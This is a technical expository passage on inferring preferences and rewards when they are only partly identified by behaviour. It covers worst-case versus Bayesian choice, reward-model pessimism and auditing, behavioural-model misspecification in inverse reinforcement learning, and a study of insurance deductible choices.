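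Mixing the actions can do slightly better. If the agent takes action 1 with a probability of 91% and action 2 otherwise, its expected loss is about 0.09 under either reward. (The paper recommends equal probabilities, but that is a mistake, since the agent would lose 0.5 under the first reward.)

### Why the best answer may not fit the data

Suppose the shop can also stock E, which has half a unit of each feature. E is worth half of θ₁ + θ₂, or 0.42, under every pair of weights on the segment. If the shop stocks C, it could lose 3.15 compared with stocking D. If it stocks E, it can lose at most 1.58 compared with stocking the better of C and D, which is never worth more than 2. E is therefore the cautious choice, even though C or D is worth more than E under every pair on the segment except the one with equal weights, where all three products tie.

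The same thing happens when the analyst has to hand over a single reward for another agent to maximise. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, two rewards fit. One gives actions 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Handing over either reward risks a loss of 1. A reward that makes action 3 the best limits the loss to 0.5, but it isn't in the identified set. Adding all weighted averages of the two rewards to the set doesn't help, because none of them makes action 3 better than both others.

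Even an analyst who only wants to be close to the true reward may need to choose an estimate outside the identified set. Suppose the reward consists of three numbers, and the identified set is the solid with corners (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). If the error is the largest difference between the estimate and the true reward in any of the three numbers, the estimate (0, 0, 0) has an error of at most 1. It lies outside the solid, because the three numbers add up to at least 1 everywhere inside it. The best estimate inside the solid is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with an error of up to 4/3.

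These results are surprising because nearly all earlier work looked for a reward inside the feasible set. When the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, though, the gain from the worst-case rule is limited. An arbitrary member of the set can be wrong by at most the distance between the two members farthest apart, and the rule can at most halve that maximum. For straight-line distance, the rule always reduces it by at least 29%.

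For planning, the gain can be much larger. The zero reward perfectly fits the behaviour of any optimal expert, but an agent that maximises it may do anything, including the worst thing possible. A reward under which only the expert's policy is optimal also fits perfectly, and its worst-case loss in the same environment is zero.

### An algorithm for comparing two policies

Finding the worst-case choice can be very hard. When the choice is a policy, even finding the worst reward for it means maximising a convex function, for which no efficient general method exists. Lazzati and Metelli therefore built their algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the easier task of estimating how much more one policy is worth than another to the person whose reward is unknown. Rob-ReL can use demonstrations by nearly optimal experts and error-free comparisons of trajectories or policies.

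The difference in value between two policies is linear in the reward, and the constraints define a convex set. Rob-ReL can therefore use standard convex optimisation to find the smallest and largest differences that fit the evidence. It takes their midpoint as the estimate and half the distance between them as the uninformativeness, as we did for θ₁ − θ₂.

The analyst usually has to estimate the policies and the transition probabilities from samples. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimate exceeds the true uninformativeness by at most ε, and the reported uninformativeness is also within ε of the true one. For S states, A actions and H stages, the number of trajectories needed to estimate each policy is at most proportional to

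SAH⁵ / (ε²ξ²),

up to logarithmic factors. Estimating the transition probabilities for the demonstrations can take up to S times as many. Doubling the number of stages multiplies these bounds by 32.

The number ξ is a margin by which at least one reward must satisfy all the constraints. If a constraint requires the expert to be perfectly optimal, no reward can satisfy it with a positive margin, because the best policy always earns at least as much as the expert's. The guarantee therefore applies only if the analyst allows the expert to fall short of the optimum by at least ξ. This tolerance serves the same purpose as the slack in confidence sets.

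In the experiment, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The objects lie on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much more Alice would value a driver who always steers right than one who always steers left, over five steps. The true difference is 0.39. The evidence is six pieces of feedback consistent with Alice's values.

Rob-ReL found that the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so it reported an estimate of 0.2 with an error of at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward from the set could have led to an error as large as 1.64. The estimate was off by 0.19, but that was partly luck. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the evidence does not establish which driver Alice prefers. The experiment used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it illustrates the rule but does not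 test the finite-sample guarantee.

### Pessimism about a fitted reward model

Researchers had earlier used a similar rule to guard against sampling error. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, consider a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, fitted by maximum likelihood to people's comparisons. They build a confidence set around the estimate, which extends farthest in the directions that the comparisons cover worst. Each policy's score is its lowest expected reward over this set, which works out as

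estimated reward − radius of the set × how poorly the data cover the policy's features.

The analyst picks the policy with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four actions, the action that looks best under the maximum likelihood estimate has an average loss of at least 0.1 at every sample size n above one, while the pessimistic choice has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

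This result helped explain why training a language model harder against a fitted reward model first raises the true reward and then lowers it, as Leo Gao and colleagues observed in 2022. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers already used a form of pessimism when they penalised the trained model for moving too far from the original.

A pessimistic choice can differ from the one that minimises worst-case loss. Suppose the shop can stock C or leave the shelf empty. C could be worth as little as −1.15 to the buyer, so a pessimistic shop leaves the shelf empty, which is worth 0. But the shop could lose 2 by not stocking C if the buyer loves feature 1, whereas it can lose at most 1.15 by stocking it. A shop that minimises its worst-case loss therefore stocks C.

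The pessimistic answer also depends on the reference each option is compared with. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Zhu and colleagues measure every policy's features relative to a reference, and suggest using the most common features in the data. If the shop uses C as its reference, C becomes the safe option, because the reward for an empty shelf could be 2 lower than for C. A pessimistic analyst who follows this suggestion will therefore favour options that resemble familiar behaviour, which is sensible only if that behaviour is acceptable.

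The guarantee is also weak if the data cover the best policy's features poorly. For example, if the shop's data include only choices between A and B, the shop cannot use pessimism to learn whether C or D is better. Lazzati and Metelli describe Zhu and colleagues' approach as close to their own but aimed at estimation error.

### Averaging over the objectives that fit

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, replaces the set with a probability distribution over rewards. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) summarises the method. Before seeing any behaviour, the analyst assigns each reward a probability, called the prior. The likelihood comes from a logit rule applied to the long-run values of actions. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the updated distribution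 over rewards. An algorithm samples from the posterior by repeatedly proposing a small change to the reward, solving the decision problem for the new reward, and keeping the change more often if it explains the behaviour better.

An analyst with a posterior over reward functions can choose a policy by planning once, using the posterior mean. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so averaging it over the posterior gives the same result as computing it under the mean reward function. The optimal policy for the mean reward function therefore has the smallest average loss.

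The difficulty is that the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of the pairs of weights on the buyer's segment. All these pairs have the same likelihood, so the data never change their relative probabilities. If the prior is uniform over the square, the posterior from unlimited data is uniform along the segment. Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide analysed this property in 2012 for partially identified models in general.

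The table shows the posterior probability that the buyer likes feature 2, given an unlimited number of choices between A and B, 70% of them for A. The normal priors on the weights are independent, centred on zero and not truncated.

| Prior for each weight | Probability that θ₂ is positive |
|---|---|
| Uniform between −2 and 2 | 63% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 73% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 88% |
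| Normal, standard deviation 0.25 | 99% |

The prior made large weights unlikely, so the most plausible way to reach a sum of 0.847 was for both weights to be positive. An analyst who reported the last figure would therefore seem to have strong evidence that the buyer likes feature 2, even though the figure depends on that prior.

### Bounds that leave out the least likely rewards

Brown and Niekum used the posterior to compromise between the average and the worst case. Their example is a hospital robot that learns to lift patients out of bed by watching people do it. Before using it, the hospital wants a limit on how much worse the robot's policy could be than the best one.

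Brown and Niekum first derive an absolute limit. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. The worst case puts all the weight on the feature where the robot and the demonstrator differ most. The demonstrations may make that reward extremely unlikely, so Brown and Niekum consider the limit too pessimistic.

Their alternative samples rewards from the posterior, computes the policy's loss under each, and reports a value that a chosen share of those losses, such as 95%, stay below. Financial analysts call this the value at risk. To allow for the limited number of samples, the method reports a slightly higher loss, such as the 961st smallest of 1,000 independent samples instead of the 950th. In tests on a grid and a driving simulator, its bounds were tighter and more accurate than those based on feature differences. It also needed several orders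 of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds.

These bounds also depend on the prior. If the shop stocks C when D was the alternative, the same unlimited data give a 95% value at risk of 2.84 with a uniform prior and 1.16 with a normal prior of standard deviation 0.5. The allowance for sampling covers only the error from drawing a limited number of rewards, so drawing more would not reveal a bad prior. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior and left the effect of other priors to future work.

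In 2020 Brown, Niekum and Marek Petrik extended the averaging approach to policies chosen with a measure of risk. This lets the analyst give extra weight to bad outcomes without considering only the worst.

### Reward centroids

Later in 2025, Lazzati and Metelli argued for averaging in their paper on reward centroids. By then they considered the worst-case rule potentially too conservative, and they objected that the policy it selects depends on the limits placed on rewards. Some limit is necessary, because without one the worst-case loss in a new environment can be infinite for every policy. They also criticised the usual prior, which is uniform over a cube of rewards between −1 and 1.

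They object that this prior makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour before anyone has observed the expert. In their example, an agent in state 1 can stay there or move to state 2, which it can never leave. State 2 offers two actions. The agent is very patient, so it moves if either action in state 2 has a higher reward than staying in state 1. Each of the three rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent moves with probability 2/3. Of the four deterministic policies, the two in which the agent stays in state 1 have probability 1/6 each, and the other two have probability 1/3 each.

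It is debatable whether this is a bias. If one town has two restaurants and another has one, the best of the three is more likely to be in the first town, and a sensible prior might reflect that. Lazzati and Metelli themselves show that the imbalance disappears on average for optimal experts if the transition probabilities are also drawn at random, though it can remain for noisy experts.

The paper's own prior makes all deterministic policies equally likely for an optimal expert. For noisy experts, it gives equal weight to all policies in which every action has at least some minimum probability. It does this by limiting state values and action advantages instead of rewards. The centroid is the average of the feasible rewards under this prior. For an entropy-regularised expert, each feasible reward is λ ln π(a|s) plus terms that depend on the state values V. The prior treats positive and negative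 values of V symmetrically, so these terms average out to zero and the centroid is λ ln π(a|s), or ln π(a|s) after rescaling. For an optimal expert who never randomises, the rescaled centroid gives 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 to the alternatives. In a state the expert never visits, each of the k actions gets 1/k.

The analyst can estimate these rewards from demonstrations alone. If the expert is optimal, the demonstrations only need to include every state the expert visits. With 10 such states, each appearing in at least 10% of trajectories, 70 trajectories recover the centroid exactly with 99% probability. Estimation is much harder with noisy experts, because the analyst must estimate the logarithms of small probabilities. With 10 states, 4 actions, a minimum action probability of 5% and a permitted error of 0.1, the theorem's guarantee requires about 30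 million trajectories, although fewer may be enough in practice.

In the original environment, the optimal policy for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward. This isn't guaranteed in a new environment, where the centroid has a serious weakness if the expert is entropy-regularised. Averaging over the value functions the expert might have makes V zero everywhere, so the centroid is the reward of an agent with no reason to look ahead.

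Suppose the noisy agent in the two-state example chooses between two buttons and presses the one for state 2 70% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.847. Observing a second, short-sighted agent with the same rewards showed that 0.405 of this came from the immediate reward and 0.442 from the value of being in state 2. If somebody swaps the buttons' effects, the centroid and the true rewards give different predictions. Under the centroid, the whole 0.847 comes from the immediate reward for pressing the button, so the agent should still press the same button 70% of the time. Under the true rewards, that button now leads away from state 2, so the log-odds fall to 0.405 − 0.442 = −0.037 and the agent would press it only 49% of the time.

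Lazzati and Metelli's simulations use a 10-by-10 grid in which the new environment also reverses the effects of the arrows. The centroid policies mostly repeat the expert's actions where the expert took them. The simulations compare these policies with one that mimics the expert as closely as possible, so they do not show whether the policies would achieve what the expert wanted.

### Distributions over a language model's objectives

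Researchers now apply Bayesian methods to language models, where the reward has too many weights for anyone to map the identified set. In 2024, Adam Yang and colleagues trained Bayesian reward models to limit over-optimisation. In 2025, Yuang Cai and colleagues proposed a faster approximate method for inferring a distribution over rewards. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses such a distribution to audit the objectives a language model has learned.

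The audited models were first trained to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, so the objective was known. The audit compares each trained model's continuations with the original model's for the same prompts. It assumes that the reward is linear in the numbers the model uses to represent a text, and it treats the trained model's continuation as "preferred" under the Bradley–Terry model. It starts from a normal prior centred on zero and updates it in five rounds, each with new pairs of texts.

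Bou and colleagues tested the inferred reward by retraining the original model on its average. With the average from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the averages from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that the later rewards were usable for retraining the model. The experiment doesn't show whether the first reward failed because of ambiguity or because it came from less data.

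The paper's main evidence that ambiguity shrank is that the posterior became much narrower. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume of plausible weights, was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five. Accuracy at predicting the preferred text was about the same, at 76% and 75%. The large difference in volume is spread over many weights. The model represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if each has its own weight, the typical standard deviation was only about 16% smaller after five rounds than after one.

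A posterior may also be narrower only because the approximation treats the weights as independent, in which case the narrowing is not evidence that the objective is less ambiguous. In the buyer's case, with a normal prior of standard deviation 1 and 100 choices between A and B, the correct posterior standard deviation of each weight is about 0.72. With 10,000 choices it is still 0.71, because the choices carry no information about the difference between the weights. An approximation with independent weights would give 0.21 and 0.02. It cannot represent a long, thin diagonal segment, so it covers only a small region in the middle.

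The distribution was more useful for detecting unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the reward's posterior variance was higher for the resulting texts. The variance ranked a text from a prompt with the keywords above one from a prompt without them 86–88% of the time, compared with 63–71% for the average reward and 56–58% for the toxicity classifier. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the variance and a text's distance from the training data. Much of this follows from the formula, because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of squared features and so grows as a text becomes more unusual.

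### Caution and arbitrary priors

The worst-case rule accounts for a buyer with weights of 2 and −1.15, however rare such buyers may be, and this can lower the average value of the product chosen. Suppose E had only 0.4 units of each feature, so that it was worth 0.34. A shop that averages over a uniform prior along the segment would choose C or D, which are each worth 0.42 on average. A cautious shop choosing one of the three products would still stock E, because E's worst-case loss is 1.66, compared with 3.15 for C or D.

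If the shop serves thousands of buyers and knows how their tastes vary, it should average the loss over the remaining objectives. The prior then comes from evidence about other people, and gains on some buyers offset losses on others. With the hospital robot, however, a single bad outcome may be irreversible. Nobody has a record of what thousands of similar demonstrators wanted, so a low average loss under a prior chosen for convenience is a poor reason to let the robot lift a patient.

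The worst-case rule needs fewer assumptions than averaging. It requires limits on the parameters, whereas averaging requires a probability for every region within those limits. The limits are also easier to dispute, because a reader can see that wider ones would raise the shop's figure from 3.15 to about 19. A prior's influence is harder to notice, because the posterior alone doesn't show whether its shape comes from the data or from the prior.

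An analyst can therefore start by computing the range of losses over the whole set. If the worst case is acceptable, the prior doesn't matter. If it isn't, the best remedy is a new kind of observation, such as the choices between C and D. When no such data are available, the analyst can average the losses under several quite different priors and see whether the recommended action changes. If it does, the recommendation depends on the prior, and the analyst needs to justify the choice of prior separately.

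Stronger assumptions about behaviour can also lower the uninformativeness index. Lazzati and Metelli note that assuming an optimal expert instead of a nearly optimal one always gives a smaller set of rewards, so the index never rises. The index covers only the rewards that the assumed model allows, so it cannot measure the loss if that model is wrong.

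## When the assumed model of the chooser is wrong

A confidence set has its stated coverage only if the agent chooses as the behavioural model assumes. If the agent doesn't, the true objective can lie outside the set, and more data may make this worse.

Suppose the shop always lists A first, and in 20% of choices the buyer takes the first product without looking at the other. In the remaining 80%, the buyer follows the logit rule with θ₁ + θ₂ = 0 and so picks A half the time. The overall share of A is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. An analyst who assumes logit choice throughout will estimate θ₁ + θ₂ at about 0.405. A nominal 95% strip from 100 choices contains the true sum in about half of all samples, and a strip from 1,000 choices almost never does. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the record, because the logit model with weights between −2 and 2 can reproduce any share of A from 2% to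 98%.

### Wrong estimates, small sets and empty sets

An analyst can detect some errors by observing several kinds of choice. Suppose the buyer's true weights are 0.63 and 0.22, and the buyer follows the logit rule when two products differ in both features but tosses a coin when they differ in only one. The buyer still picks A over B 70% of the time and C over D 60% of the time, as before. The analyst then adds the third comparison, between products F and G, which differ only by F's extra unit of feature 1. The logit model predicts that the buyer will pick F 65% of the time, but the buyer picks it 50% of the time, so no pair of weights fits all three shares.

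Maximum likelihood still returns an estimate. With equal numbers of each kind of choice, it converges to about (0.41, 0.21), which predicts shares of 65%, 55% and 60%. Every prediction is wrong by 5 or 10 percentage points, but no other weights make the observed choices more probable. With 10,000 choices of each kind, the usual standard error of θ₁ is 0.012, but the estimate is 0.22 too low.

Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood generally converges to the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Econometricians call this the pseudo-true value. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) takes a similar approach to models that predict only a set of possible choices.

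A confidence set built from three overlapping strips behaves differently. The table shows its range for θ₁ if the observed shares equal the true ones. For comparison, the middle column shows the range if the buyer had picked F 65% of the time.

| Choices of each kind | Range of θ₁ if F's share is 65% | Range of θ₁ if F's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 to 1.12 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 to 0.67 | Empty |

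With 100 choices of each kind, the wrong model gives a range about a third as wide as the right one would, and the range excludes the true weight of 0.63. The range is narrow because the conditions conflict under the wrong model, so few weights come close to satisfying all of them. At about 250 choices of each kind, the range becomes empty.

Molinari describes how an empty set can serve as a test of the model, though it doesn't show which assumption failed. Likelihood-ratio sets can't be used this way because they are never empty. Each candidate is compared with the best-fitting one, which is always in the set.

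### Intervals that allow for a wrong model

Maria Ponomareva and Elie Tamer showed in 2011 that when an analyst fits a straight line to outcomes recorded as ranges, the set of possible slopes can shrink, and so look more precise, as the line fits worse. Suppose people report ranges for the value of a small, medium or large screen, and the analyst assumes that each step up in size changes the value by the same amount. The ranges for small and large screens are both 0 to 4. If the range for medium screens is also 0 to 4, the change per step could be anything from −2 to 2. If people like medium screens best and report 3 to 7 for them, the change must be between −1 and 1. With a range of 3.9 to 7.9, it must be between −0.1 and 0.1, and with 4.1 to 8.1 no straight line fits.

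Andrews and Kwon (2024) call this spurious precision in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, and warn that tests of a model's assumptions often fail to detect a wrong model.

The driver who chooses between a toll road and a free one illustrates both problems. Suppose the toll averages 3 on trips where the driver pays and 2.50 on trips where the driver declines, and the toll road saves 10 minutes on average in both cases. The value of a minute then seems to be at least 0.30 and at most 0.25, which is impossible. The bounds conflict because an employer refunds half of every toll on the trips where the driver pays. The true value is therefore between 0.15 and 0.25.

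If each estimated bound has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent, a standard 95% interval extends each bound outward by 1.96 standard errors. When the estimates equal the true averages, the interval runs from 0.261 to 0.289. This is about a third of the width of an ordinary interval for a point estimate with the same standard error, and it excludes every value the driver could really have. Only about 16% of samples would produce an empty interval, which would reveal that the model is wrong.

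Andrews and Kwon relax the inequalities by the smallest amount that allows some parameter to satisfy them, then build confidence sets for the resulting pseudo-true values. In 2020, Jörg Stoye proposed a simpler interval for a single parameter with an upper and a lower bound. In most cases, the analyst combines a 90% interval for the identified set with an ordinary 95% interval for a weighted average of the two bounds. For the driver, this average is 0.275, with a standard error of 0.014, and the combined interval runs from 0.247 to 0.303. This interval is twice as wide as the standard one and cannot be empty.

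These intervals correctly reflect the sampling error in the pseudo-true value, but 0.275 is not what a minute is worth to the driver. To estimate that, the analyst must know something about how the model fails. *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (2018) constructs intervals for analysts who can state in advance which conditions may be wrong and by how much. It also proves that the data cannot substantively replace that judgement. If the analyst knows about the refunds and lowers the bound from the paid trips by 0.15, the range becomes 0.15 to 0.25, which is correct. Relaxing both bounds by 0.05 instead gives 0.25 to 0.30, which excludes nearly all of the correct range.

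### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an analyst who doubts the behavioural model cannot learn both it and the objective from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. They start from the fact that any reward fits any behaviour under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

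A buyer who picks A 70% of the time may be following the logit rule with θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.847. A buyer with θ₁ + θ₂ = −0.847 who follows the reverse rule, picking worse options more often, would behave identically. So would a buyer who picks A 70% of the time out of habit, whatever their weights. Observing more situations may not help, because reversing both the preferences and the choice rule leaves behaviour unchanged in every situation.

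The paper's main argument is that we can't dismiss the strange explanations as too complicated. It measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so adding a few lines to a program for any explanation gives a program for the behaviour. A few more lines turn that into an explanation in which the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Another short addition gives one in which the person cares only about the next action and gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do. These explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.

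Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it but is bad at doing so.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results also depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could make the reasonable explanation the shortest. The argument about reversed preferences is harder to avoid by changing the language, because it needs only a language in which adding two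 minus signs makes a program slightly longer.

The paper concludes that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that cannot be learned from observation alone. People routinely infer one another's preferences and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Such assumptions can be quite weak. Suppose only that the buyer never picks a worse option more often than a better one. The choices between A and B then imply θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 0, and those between C and D imply θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 0. The weights that satisfy both inequalities form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2), which covers a quarter of the original square. We learn that the buyer doesn't dislike feature 1 and cares about it at least as much as feature 2, but not whether the buyer likes feature 2.

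The triangle contains the true weights of the buyer who tosses a coin between F and G, whereas the logit model produced a set for that buyer that was too small or empty. But the assumption behind the triangle can also fail. If the buyer who sometimes takes the first product on the list slightly preferred B, they would still choose A more than half the time.

### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

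In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Joar Skalse expects every behavioural model of people to be somewhat wrong, because a complete account of how people turn preferences into behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors are harmless when the analyst has unlimited data. By one standard, an error is harmless if every inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter standard requires every inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, which matters when an agent can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

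| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any error, provided the best actions are the most frequent ones in every state | A wrong temperature |
| Entropy-regularised | A wrong temperature, and some others that are hard to characterise | A wrong temperature |

The result for the Boltzmann model is the sequential counterpart of the buyer's triangle. If the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, the analyst can fit the Boltzmann model and still get a reward with the right optimal policies, whatever form the agent's error rates take. The fitted reward will usually be wrong about how much worse the other actions are, because the analyst infers this from the error rates.

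Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that under all three models, even tiny errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can have large effects on the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the rewards rank all policies identically) to 1 (the rewards rank them in opposite order). If actions affect the next state at all, any error in the discount factor, however small, allows a distance of about 0.5 or more between the true and inferred rewards. This matters in practice because estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

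Potential shaping causes the problem, because its effects cancel only at one discount factor. Suppose the noisy agent in the two-state example has a discount factor of 0.91, but the analyst assumes 0.90. The agent moves to state 2 in 70% of its choices. One reward that fits this behavior gives 90.85 more for moving to state 2 than for moving to state 1, but makes being in state 2 worth 100 less. At 0.90, the future loss counts as 90, so moving to state 2 has a net advantage of 0.85, which matches the agent's log-odds. At 0.91, the loss counts as 91 and the advantage becomes −0.15. Anyone who plans with this reward and the correct discount factor will always go to state 1.

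Extreme rewards cause this reversal. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, state 2 can be worth at most about 0.6 less than state 1, and the same error lowers the advantage by only 0.006. A slightly wrong discount factor therefore matters much less when an analyst can credibly limit the reward, unless the agent is almost indifferent. Skalse and Abate also suggest that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but they note that the true reward must satisfy the restriction.

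Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. In a model where a coin is fair, a reward of 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails adds nothing on average, so behaviour can't rule it out. If heads actually comes up 51% of the time, the same reward adds an average of 20 per toss.

Small errors in the predicted behaviour can also reverse the inferred preferences. An agent that slightly prefers state 2 might go there 50.1% of the time, compared with 49.9% for one that slightly prefers state 1. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of agents exist in every model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including both noisy models. A confidence set allows for sampling errors of this size, but not for errors in the model.

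These results, like the earlier ones on changes of environment, concern the worst reward that fits the choices, so they don't show how large the error usually is.

### Insurance deductibles

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) relax one doubtful assumption and measure how much precision this loses. They study 111,890 American households that bought car collision insurance from one company between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a claim that it pays itself. A lower deductible costs more, so the choice is evidence of how strongly the household dislikes risk.

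| Deductible | Share of households |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1.1% |
| $200 | 15.2% |
| $250 | 13.7% |
| $500 | 65.4% |
| $1,000 | 4.6% |

Earlier studies usually assumed that households considered every deductible on offer. On average, a $250 deductible cost $65 a year more than a $500 one, and the average probability of a claim was 8.8%. A household that chose the $250 deductible therefore paid $65 to avoid an expected loss of about $22, so it must be quite averse to risk if it considered both options. But if the sales agent never mentioned the $500 deductible, the choice is no evidence of how the household would compare the two.

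Barseghyan and colleagues assume that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles. They don't restrict which ones, or how the options a household considered depend on its attitude to risk. Their other assumptions are more conventional. Households maximise expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion, so wealth doesn't affect their choices between risks. They know their probability of a claim, which the researchers estimate from the company's records. Risk aversion varies across households between 0 and 0.03, following a flexible beta distribution.

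At most two options can be missing from a household's list, so the household always chooses one of its three favourites. The share of households that choose the $1,000 deductible, for example, can't exceed the share that rank it among their top three. The analyst can calculate the second share from each candidate distribution of risk aversion and test whether the inequality holds. Similar inequalities apply to groups of deductibles. Barseghyan and colleagues check them for all households together and for 64 groups of households with similar prices and claim probabilities.

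The 95% confidence set for the mean and variance of risk aversion includes populations with a mean of about 0.001 and a variance on the order of 0.000001. The 95% interval for the mean alone, obtained by calibrated projection, runs from 0.00105 to 0.00347. To avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, a household at the lower end would pay a risk premium (the amount above the expected loss of $100) of up to $62, and one at the upper end would pay up to $307. The data are also consistent with a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk.

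The table compares this interval with estimates that rely on stronger assumptions.

| Assumption about the deductibles considered | Mean risk aversion | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| At least three, in any pattern | 0.00105 to 0.00347 | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, with all lists of the same length equally likely | 0.00167 to 0.00170 | $115 to $117 |
| At least three, with a separate probability for each deductible | 0.00260 to 0.00264 | $211 to $216 |
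| All (Cohen and Einav, 2007) | 0.00310 | $267 |
| All, with distorted probabilities (an earlier study, 2013) | 0.00113 | $68 |

The intervals in the second and third rows are 60 to 80 times narrower than the one in the first row, but they don't overlap, so at least one of the models behind them is almost certainly wrong. The data reject the model in which all lists of the same length are equally likely. That model implies a risk premium of $86 to $88 for the household at the 25th percentile of risk aversion, while the weaker assumptions allow at most $78.

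Both narrow models are special cases of the one in the first row, so the broader model is correct whenever either of them is, and it can be correct when both are wrong. This is why weaker assumptions give wider sets that are more likely to contain the truth.

The last two rows are less directly comparable. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied Israeli drivers. The 2013 study used different American data and allowed households to misjudge probabilities, which raised its total risk premium to $91. Barseghyan and colleagues correctly emphasise that risk aversion much lower than Cohen and Einav's estimate can explain the choices, but that estimate also lies inside the interval, so the interval doesn't show that risk aversion is low.

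The study gives stronger evidence against the assumption that households considered every option. Under that assumption the identified set is empty. The model can fit the data if it assumes that each household considered at least three options, but not if it assumes at least four. If the number of options a household considered doesn't depend on its risk aversion, at least 76% of households must have overlooked some options.

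Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 cut the premium by exactly as much as raising it from $200 to $250, although the second increase added only half as much to the household's possible loss. A household that finds the first increase worthwhile should therefore almost always accept the second. Yet more households chose $200 than chose $100 and $250 combined. Ordinary logit noise can't explain this, but a model in which households consider only some of the available deductibles can.

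The interval still depends on the remaining assumptions. A household that overestimates its probability of an accident would look more averse to risk than it is, whichever deductibles it considered. Barseghyan and colleagues also allow for random errors in how households value the options. With errors of about 10% of the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the range for mean risk aversion barely changes. At 25% the lower limit falls, and at 50% the confidence set includes a population in which nobody is averse to risk.
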